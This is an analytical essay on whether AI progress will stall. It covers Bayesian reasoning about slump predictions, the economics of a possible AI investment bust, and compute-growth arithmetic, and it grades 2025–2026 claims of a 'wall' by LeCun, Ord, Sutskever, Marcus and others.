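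If there have been two slumps, the odds of one in the next five years start at 10 to 60, or 1 to 6. Vague warnings appear in almost every period. If the chance of seeing such a warning is 95 percent before a slump and 90 percent otherwise, the likelihood ratio L is only 1.06, and seeing one raises the probability of a slump from 14 to 15 percent.

A specific argument that names a mechanism and fits the evidence should be harder to make when nothing is wrong. Suppose the chance of seeing one is 60 percent before a slump and 20 percent otherwise. L is then 3, and

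1/6 × 3 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33 percent. If there has been only one slump, the odds start at 1 to 13, and the same argument raises the probability from 7 to 19 percent. In both cases the argument more than doubles the probability of a slump, but a slump is still less likely than not. For a slump to be more likely than not, L would have to be above 6 with two past slumps, or above 13 with one.

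A second argument of the same strength, based on separate evidence, would multiply the odds by 3 again. With two past slumps, that would raise the probability from 33 percent to 60 percent. An article that repeats the first argument should not change the probability.

The starting odds also depend on what the argument is about. All the leading methods before deep learning eventually stalled, so a reader might reasonably start with even odds that the current method will stall within some longer period. An argument with an L of 3 would then raise the probability to 75 percent.

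Piekniewski's post contained evidence of very different strengths. He reported that Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day in early 2018. People tweet less for all sorts of reasons, so L is close to 1 for this evidence. He also argued that image-recognition networks had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times as much computation as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012. This was better evidence, but it concerned one kind of task. It could have supported a fairly confident prediction about image recognition, where the starting odds of a stall were higher, but Piekniewski used it to support a prediction about deep learning in general, and probably AI as a whole.

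## Would an AI investment bust now stop technical progress?

An *investment bust* is a sharp fall in private spending on AI and in the value of AI companies. A *capability winter* is a period of years in which the best AI systems hardly improve. Either could happen without the other, though predictions of a bust often sound like predictions of a winter.

A bust could cause a capability winter in stages. If revenue disappoints investors and lenders, the companies that build data centres cut their spending. Computing power then grows more slowly, and researchers have less of it for training models and testing ideas. But each stage may not lead to the next. In an exchange on Todd's newsletter, one person argued that a bust would slow AI down by breaking the exponential growth of investment. The other agreed that this would happen if investment stayed low, but pointed out that share prices can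 crash without investment falling much.

### The money in late 2026

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet alone has committed to more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total covers many years and is not all for AI, since some of Meta's leases run for 30 years and the count includes items such as content licences. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts capital spending by five technology giants in 2026 alone at up to $828 billion.

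Their existing businesses can no longer pay for all of this. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the five companies in Bloomberg's count was growing by about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing by only 23 percent. On those trends, free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, would have turned negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. But Alphabet's was already negative by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, and Meta's followed in October, according to Phillips (2026), *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

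The gap widens quickly at these growth rates. Suppose spending and operating cash both stand at $800 billion a year. A year later the companies would need

800 × (1.70 − 1.23) = $376 billion

from lenders and shareholders. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its calculation, because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over its working life.

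If outside funding stopped, these companies could still pay for roughly their current level of spending from their own cash. A credit squeeze would therefore be more likely to stop spending from growing than to make it collapse. But some of that cash comes from renting chips to AI companies, so it would shrink if those customers failed.

Investors' views on AI have been hard to judge. Meta's shares fell sharply in October after results that looked strong at first glance, and a week later worries about AI spending helped cut the value of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 by $1 trillion. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest flotation on record. According to the Associated Press, the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week but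 were about 45 percent above it by 4 December.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and that spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Not counting revenue, $81 billion would pay for about two years of computing at the third-quarter rate, but only about one year if spending kept growing that fast. This makes Anthropic more exposed than Alphabet to a change in investor sentiment.

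### How much would progress slow?

Researchers describe the resources behind a model as *effective training computation*. This is the computation that went into training it, multiplied by the gain from better methods and data. Over a year it grows by a factor of

G = s × h × a

where s is the growth in spending on training, h is the growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, and a is the growth in algorithmic efficiency. If a is 2, developers need half as much computation as a year earlier to reach the same level of ability.

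Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts s at 3.5 and h at 1.49. Multiplied together they give 5.2, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5 for the yearly growth in training computation. The last factor is much less certain. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lay between 2 and 50, and joked that his answer might depend on what he had eaten for breakfast. With these figures

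G = 3.5 × 1.49 × 10 ≈ 52

If spending stays flat, s is 1 and G falls to about 15. If spending halves, G is about 7.5 in the year of the cut, then returns to about 15 if spending holds steady at the lower level.

Other estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of roughly 3-fold or 4-fold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei. A larger problem for the model is that efficiency may depend on spending. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs. Much of the rest came from a few methods that save more compute as runs get larger.

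The best example is the transformer design that language models use. Compared with an older design, it reached the same performance with 6.3 times less computation in a very small run, and with 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The saving therefore grew roughly as computation to the power 0.42. If all efficiency gains worked this way, a would be

a = (s × h)<sup>0.42</sup>

which is 2.0 at the recent pace of spending but only 1.2 if spending is flat.

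| Spending on training | G if a is 10 | G if a is 3 | G if a depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold | 52 | 16 | 10 |
| Stays flat | 15 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Halves | 7.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

These factors exaggerate the effect on what models can do, because ability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective computation. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If the index follows the logarithm exactly, flat spending would cut the yearly gain to

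14 × ln 15 / ln 52 ≈ 10 points

when a is 10, to about 8 points when a is 3, and to between 3 and 4 points when all efficiency gains depend on scale. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. Only the last of these cases comes near a capability winter.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and had to extrapolate the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, and notes that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training computation. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show what would happen in a bust. Researchers also need chips for experiments and for producing training data, and the laboratories' total computing power was still growing quickly. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025.

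### What would soften the blow?

Chips don't disappear when investors lose money. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this year's sales count as 1, last year's were 0.4 and the year before's 0.16, so all the chips sold so far add up to about 1.67. With flat spending, better chips would add 1.49 next year:

(1.67 + 1.49) / 1.67 ≈ 1.9

The world's stock of computing power would therefore still grow by about 90 percent. Even if spending halved, the stock would grow by about 45 percent, as long as few old chips went out of service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic, and finds no reason to expect a "wall" even if growth in computing power slows around 2029.

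The leading laboratories could also use a larger share of the world's existing AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used only 15 to 20 percent of those in operation at the end of 2025. The price of renting a chip has since risen by about 30 percent, but a bust would lower it as other customers left. Invezz's *The AI bubble may burst, but it won’t be as bad* (2025) argues that owners of idle data centres would cut their prices sharply, which would help the AI developers that survived. A laboratory might then be able to rent as much computing power as before on a smaller budget.

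This would work for a few years at most, because chips lose their value quickly. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year, then after five years a new chip offers

1.49<sup>5</sup> ≈ 7.3

times as much for the money. A data centre that stood idle for that long would still have a valuable building and power connection, but its chips would be worth little. The improvement in chips also depends on the boom. Nvidia and its rivals can afford expensive new designs because they sell so many, and a slump in sales would spread the cost of each design over fewer chips, as happened to the makers of Lisp machines.

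Debt makes it harder to cut spending in a sensible order. In August, the big companies had $1.09 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, Murugaboopathy reported for Reuters, nearly four times the lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. If demand disappointed, they might have to keep paying for capacity they could not easily shed. They might then cut spending that is quicker to stop, such as research budgets and orders for new chips.

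The loans behind Anthropic's chips show how trouble could spread. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of the debt and could owe up to $29 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5 percent on the unguaranteed part, which is also repaid last. Google similarly backs $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

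Epoch AI concludes that lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. The evidence is fairly strong for periods when the industry is doing well, since lenders arranged much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. It is weaker for a bust, when the guarantees on that financing would pass the losses to companies that supply the next generation of chips.

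Governments could step in, as they did in the 1980s out of fear of Japan. The equivalent fear now is of China, which could benefit in the long term from an American bust, according to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025). But the sums involved are now much larger. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $1 billion over ten years. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in nine days, or in about a month if DARPA's figure is adjusted for inflation. A rich government could keep one or two laboratories going but would struggle to replace the whole build-out, which came to 1.4 percent of American GDP early in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China would also start far behind, since a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the biggest American one.

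AI itself might make up for some of the lost money by doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that programmers working on OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding tasks on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. But AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Laboratories short of computing power would therefore be less able to find out which of their many ideas work.

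### Were the busts of 1987 and 2001 similar?

People who expect AI to survive a bust usually compare it with the telecoms crash. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew too slowly to pay for it. Share prices began to collapse in 2000, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The cables stayed in the ground, though much of the fibre was still unused. Fortune (2026) describes how the long-term winners of earlier building booms inherited the infrastructure, including cheaper bandwidth.

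Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) calls the AI boom a "productive bubble" whose infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that paid for it. It also separates whether the technology works from whether today's investments pay off. That distinction is right, but the comparison with fibre is weaker than it looks. Engineers can make old fibre carry far more data by replacing the equipment at its ends, but they can't speed up an old chip in the same way. The internet could also grow for years after 2001 on spare capacity, whereas developers of new AI models have relied on several times more computing power every year. A glut of old chips would therefore help people who use AI more than people trying to improve it.

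The slump after the expert-systems bust lasted two decades, by Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, but the bust did little to slow the growth of computing power, because most computer buyers had no interest in AI. Neural network researchers could keep working while their machines got faster. If AI spending collapsed now, a large part of the demand for advanced chips would disappear.

Senator compares the two AI booms in more detail, setting aside what language models can eventually do. Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985, while companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. He also counted the papers at a leading AI conference with "large language models" in their titles, and found one in 2022 and 264 in 2025. Research that has concentrated on one method so quickly could be badly disrupted if the method fell out of favour.

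Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In *disillusionment*, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, companies shut down pilot projects, and research funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In *realism*, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than either extreme. He also warns that something other than revenue could start a winter. Companies racing one another could release a dangerous system, and a disaster could lead to heavy regulation and the loss of research funding.

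Senator's argument is weak where it ties each ending to how well the technology meets expectations, because the internet met them in the long run and still had a crash on the way. His evidence for possible disillusionment, a finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, is also dated. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, more than five times its level at the end of 2025. Expert systems never gained customers at anything like that rate. The comparison with expert systems is more useful for what it suggests about researchers, who moved on to machine learning and other methods after those systems failed, so a bust might redirect research rather than end it.

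### The arguments of 2026

In *Foreign Affairs* in October, the investor Ruchir Sharma made one of the strongest cases for expecting a bust, and it does not depend on the technology failing. According to 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay, he accepts that AI is valuable but thinks companies have overstated how well the business is doing. Technology giants invest in AI companies, which spend the money on the giants' services, so the giants get their own money back as revenue. He also points to hidden debt, such as leases not yet on balance sheets, and expects rising long-term interest rates to burst the bubble.

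Morgan Stanley counted about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven large companies, on top of $770 billion in debts and leases already on their balance sheets, as Axios reported in *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The circular payments are harder to judge than the debt, because a laboratory that spends an investor's money on chips may also be using them to serve real customers. But even Sharma expects a shake-out among some 70,000 AI start-ups rather than a capability winter, with a few survivors carrying the technology forward.

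Some optimists would welcome a milder slowdown. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a Wall Street veteran's view that limits on spending are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". If companies borrow less now, they will have less to repay when growth slows.

Growth in computing power will probably slow even without a bust. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, sustaining fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. A bust would bring forward a slowdown that was already likely, so forecasters should not attribute all of the slowdown to the bust.

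A capability winter could also cause an investment bust. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) that researchers might hit an unforeseen difficulty that they could not solve quickly, and that this could cause a financial crash because so many investors expect steady progress. The bust and the winter would then coincide even though the bust had not caused the winter.

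The order of events would help to distinguish a financial bust from a technical stall. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which means that much of the computing power due in 2027 is already under construction. If rising interest rates caused a bust, models should keep improving for a year or so as the nearly finished data centres opened, unless their owners ran out of money first. If models stopped improving while spending was still rising, the cause would be technical, and cheap idle chips would do much less to revive progress.

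## What do these lessons say about current claims of a wall?

Most of the well-known claims since 2025 that AI is nearing a wall concern its methods rather than its money. The record of earlier predictions suggests asking six questions about each of them:

1. What will stall?
2. By what mechanism?
3. In which method?
4. By when?
5. What could take the method's place, and is anyone working on it?
6. What result would prove the claim wrong?

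A claim can answer all six questions and still be false, but if it leaves most of them unanswered, nobody can check whether it is right or make much use of it.

### What AI could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

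Mathematics changed even more. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used as their example of a problem that needs insight.

The third body of evidence comes from inside OpenAI, where *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often the company's programming agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79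 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The figures for longer tasks are better than they look. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate:

0.46² ≈ 0.21

The actual rate was 35 percent. This weakly suggests that the agents do not go off track at a higher rate as a job goes on, though researchers may give them different kinds of tasks when the job is long.

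All of these results come from work done on a computer, and a program can check the answers in much of that work, so they are strong evidence about some claims of a wall and weak evidence about others.

### Language and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of the view that language models are a dead end. In January 2025 he said at Davos that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning, and that "LLMs are not capable of any of this" (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*). He expected a new kind of AI design to emerge within three to five years.

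A language model picks from a fixed list of words, so it can give each one a probability. LeCun called predicting video by the same technique "completely intractable", because the next second of a scene could look different in far too many ways to list. He wants to build *world models* instead, which he describes in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) as systems that predict how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A machine could use one to compare several actions before choosing.

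The reasoning part of his 2025 claim has failed. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can reason, by any ordinary meaning of the word. He said developers were trying to "bolt some warts" onto language models to make them reason a little, and he could argue that this describes reasoning models, but developers made those models by training language models further. The planning part also looks wrong for work on a computer, since agents now complete a third of the research tasks that would take a person most of a day.

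LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences, but maintained that the next breakthrough in AI would not come from them, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of a Korea Herald report. "Predictable" seems a poor description of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. Programming and mathematics may suit these models because a computer can check the results, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. If that is the reason, the models should also improve at any physical task that engineers can simulate and score, which LeCun's explanation does not imply.

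LeCun's claim about the physical world is still unresolved. At Davos in January 2026 he said that language models had succeeded "because language is easy", Fortune (2026) reported. In July he called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). That is too strong, since current models can describe a photograph or read a chart. But he is right that nobody sells a robot that can do general housework, or a *level-five* car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's taxis work only in areas the company has chosen.

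LeCun often adds that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. But in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever pointed out that the teenager starts with excellent vision, which may come largely from evolution. Sutskever thought that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. The few hours of practice therefore build on a great deal of earlier preparation, and comparing them with a machine's entire training exaggerates the gap.

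LeCun also doubts that today's methods will produce reliable agents. "I personally don't think we're going to have generalized reliable agentic systems" without world models, he said in June 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk’s xAI a ‘failure’*. OpenAI's agents are not yet a counterexample, since they have a 25 percent success rate on some programming tasks. But this claim has the same weakness as Marcus's claim about hybrids. An agent that solves an ARC-AGI-3 environment has presumably learned what its actions do there, so someone could say it contains a world model. Unless LeCun says which designs count as having world models, people might take a reliable agent built from a language model as proof that he was right.

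LeCun's argument is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo, as in driving. An agent that writes software needs less foresight, because it can run the code, read the error message and try again.

LeCun has a financial interest in this view, since his company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. But he already held the view while working for Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so it did not originate with his interest in AMI Labs.

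Brooks made a narrower prediction about the physical world in March 2025. "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036," he wrote, adding that walking humanoid robots would stay too dangerous for people to stand close to unless engineers invented new types of mechanical system. He specified what will lag, for how long, and, for walking robots, what could change the outcome. Only "pathetic" needs a definition, which a standard set of tasks, such as tying shoelaces or threading a needle, would supply. The prediction covers another nine years, and the 2026 results on mathematics and software don't bear on it.

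### What another step of reinforcement learning costs

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most precise recent claim of a limit. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he compared two ways of using more computation on a reasoning model. A company can do more reinforcement learning (RL) during training, or it can let the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it.

OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that 100 times more thinking raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The line for RL was half as steep on a scale where each step means ten times more computation, so an equal gain takes twice as many steps:

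100² = 10,000 times more RL

Ord then estimated how much more RL it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining. Other researchers had found that a model needs roughly 1,000 times more thinking to make up for 100 times less training, and squaring that 1,000 gives 1,000,000 times more RL.

RL had seemed a bargain because companies started with so little of it. If R is the amount of RL computation divided by the amount of pretraining, ten times more RL multiplies the total cost of training by

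(1 + 10R) / (1 + R)

When R is 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total training cost by only 9 percent. When R is 1, meaning RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase makes the total cost 5.5 times larger, and as R grows further, that multiple soon approaches ten. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached an R of 1. Ord expected that other companies might get one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

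Ord's claim does well on the six questions. He names the method, explains the mechanism with numbers, gives an approximate end point and identifies longer thinking as the remaining source of gains. He repeats the main claim in a preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, writing that such increases "will soon be impractical" and that most further gains from this approach will raise the cost of using the models.

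In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that letting a model think for longer is often more efficient when the model can already solve the task. But it noted that there is little data on how RL scales, that RL methods have probably become much more efficient since o1, and that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. It added that more RL can teach a model to do things it could not do before, however long it thought.

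Efficiency matters a great deal here, because Ord's million assumes the methods of 2025. At the recent fivefold yearly growth in training computation, a millionfold increase would take 8.6 years. If better methods also made each unit of computation three times as effective every year, the combined growth would be 15-fold and the wait would be

ln 1,000,000 / ln 15 ≈ 5.1 years

With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, it would be 3.5 years, compared with a little under three for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These figures are optimistic, since spending can't grow like this for long and nobody has published a reliable rate for RL. Even so, they imply that progress from this one source would slow rather than stop.

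The events of 2026 do not show whether Ord was right about costs, because companies rarely say how much of an improvement came from RL, longer thinking or better methods. Thinking does seem to have become expensive, as he expected. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. But Ord was probably too pessimistic when he suggested more broadly that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". Longer thinking can help a model find a proof, but it is hard to explain a rise on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months by longer thinking alone.

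### Learning that does not carry over

Sutskever gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. He told Patel that current methods "will go some distance and then peter out". He said the models would keep improving but would not become machines that learn as people do. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and concluded that the field was returning to an age of research.

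He thinks the main obstacle is that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said a second student, who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well, will probably have the better career. He also described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, and when he complained about that one, it brought back the first. He thinks companies unintentionally make this worse by designing their RL training around the tests they want to do well on.

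The obstacle is believable. We would expect systems that do well where their training was thorough to have uneven success rates, such as 79 and 25 percent on different parts of the same research job. Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may also have come from training on similar games once the format was public, a practice Sutskever complained about. The mathematical results are better evidence of generalisation, because the models couldn't have memorised proofs that didn't exist yet, but they come from the field where automatic checking makes training easiest.

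As a forecast, though, "some distance" could mean one year or ten. Patel asked what stalling would look like and suggested that revenue might stop at a few hundred billion dollars. Sutskever replied that the companies would all look very similar and might still earn "stupendous" revenue. By that description, AI could stall while sales boomed and the models kept improving. Sutskever also declined to describe his alternative, saying that companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

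Sutskever could turn his remark about scale into a testable prediction by naming a few jobs that he expects models to still do badly when training computation reaches 100 times its late-2025 level. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, that will take about 2.9 years, until autumn 2028. His one dated forecast is that a system able to learn as well as a human will arrive in 5 to 20 years, between late 2030 and late 2045.

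A closely related claim is that language models cannot learn on the job. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can read notes about yesterday's work, but doing the work does not change it. A new employee, by contrast, gets better at the job over months. In 2026, a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued that no amount of reading notes can duplicate this *continual learning*. The commenter quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that developers cannot add it by changing the later stages of training.

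This correctly describes how most models work, but it implies a stall only if nothing can substitute for learning on the job. Possible substitutes include longer and better notes, frequent retraining on records of past work, and a new model every few months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. If that gain came mainly from new models and better tools, no single agent had learned its job, but the researchers who used the agents still had a better assistant in October.

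A fair test would give an agent the same job for six months, with its weights fixed but note-taking allowed, and compare its performance in the first and last months. If new human employees improved over that time and the agent did not, the obstacle would be real. If the agent kept pace with them, employers would have little reason to care how it learned. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the claim remains unsettled. It deserves more attention than most because nearly every job requires this kind of learning.

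### Marcus's forecasts for 2026

Gary Marcus, who argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning was hitting a wall, now publishes yearly lists of predictions. He counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. For 2026, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on world models and hybrid systems would increase. He also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked.

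Marcus's predictions are better than the essay because they have dates, but several were too safe to be informative. Marcus said the AGI prediction would no longer surprise many people. The prediction about home robots seems to be holding, since LeCun was still pointing to their absence in the summer. It was also a fair challenge to the companies promising them.

Marcus's peak-bubble prediction was the boldest, and it has done worst. He added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so it is unclear what would have refuted the prediction. In November 2026 he conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and that he could never say when investors would lose faith. He still thought the end might be near, citing six-month falls of 29 percent in Nvidia's shares and 54 percent in shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

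In the same post he wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. The flotation came six days later, and working back from the first-day rise gives a valuation at the offer price of

1.75 / 1.17 ≈ $1.5 trillion

which was exactly his figure. But by 4 December the company was worth roughly $2.2 trillion. He had judged the mood of one week very well, and it changed within the month. None of this bears on whether the models will stop improving.

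### Grades in December 2026

| Claim | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2025: language models cannot reason | What counts as reasoning | Failed |
| LeCun, 2025: they cannot plan complex tasks | What counts as complex | Failing for work on a computer |
| LeCun, 2026: the next breakthrough will not come from them | What counts as a breakthrough, and by when | Too vague |
| LeCun, 2026: no reliable general agents without world models | Which designs count | Live |
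| Brooks, 2025: robot hands will stay far behind human ones beyond 2036 | A measure of dexterity | Live |
| Ord, 2025: cheap gains from more RL are nearly over | Data that companies keep private | Live |
| Sutskever, 2025: current methods will peter out | A date and a measure | Too vague |
| Byrnes: later training cannot give language models continual learning | A date and a test | Live |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | A definition of AGI | Live, but few expected otherwise |
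| Marcus: 2025 was the peak of the bubble | What would refute it | Doing badly |

The failed claim was about what language models could do at the time, and it implied limits on what further training could add. The claims that are still unresolved mostly concern physical work, reliability or cost, partly because progress in those areas is slower to measure. No one in the table predicts that AI as a whole will stop advancing. LeCun told his audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were "on a good path" towards human-level intelligence, which allows for plenty of progress.

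### How much can a few old cases prove?

A reader could object that these lessons rest on too little history. AI has had only one or two general slumps, and they came when the field was small and had few paying customers. Today large companies fund it, and nearly all of them use the same basic method. AI has also started to do AI research, whereas no expert system ever helped to design its successor. OpenAI said in September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

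This objection is right that two slumps make a poor base rate, and that past waits for a substitute varied too much to show how long the next one would be. Automated research might shorten the wait, though OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. By the same reasoning, optimists cannot treat the failure of earlier warnings as strong evidence that the present ones will fail.

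But some of the six questions do not depend on history. No matter who funds AI, nobody can grade a claim without a date, and the leading method is at least as likely to stall as the whole field.

The uniformity of today's industry makes it harder to judge whether a substitute would emerge if large language models stalled. LeCun complained in Fortune that the "AI industry is completely LLM-pilled," and if every laboratory depends on one method, a stall would hit all of them at once. Sutskever thinks a replacement could begin with small experiments. He told Patel that the 2012 network AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel answered that researchers recognised the transformer's importance only after testing it at increasingly large scales, which a small company might not be able to afford.

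LeCun and Sutskever both have money to try alternatives to current methods. LeCun's AMI Labs has $1 billion, and Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion. Those sums are small compared with the industry's spending, but neural network research had almost no funding after 1969. Anyone persuaded by their case against current methods should also consider that their laboratories might help AI keep advancing if those methods stall.
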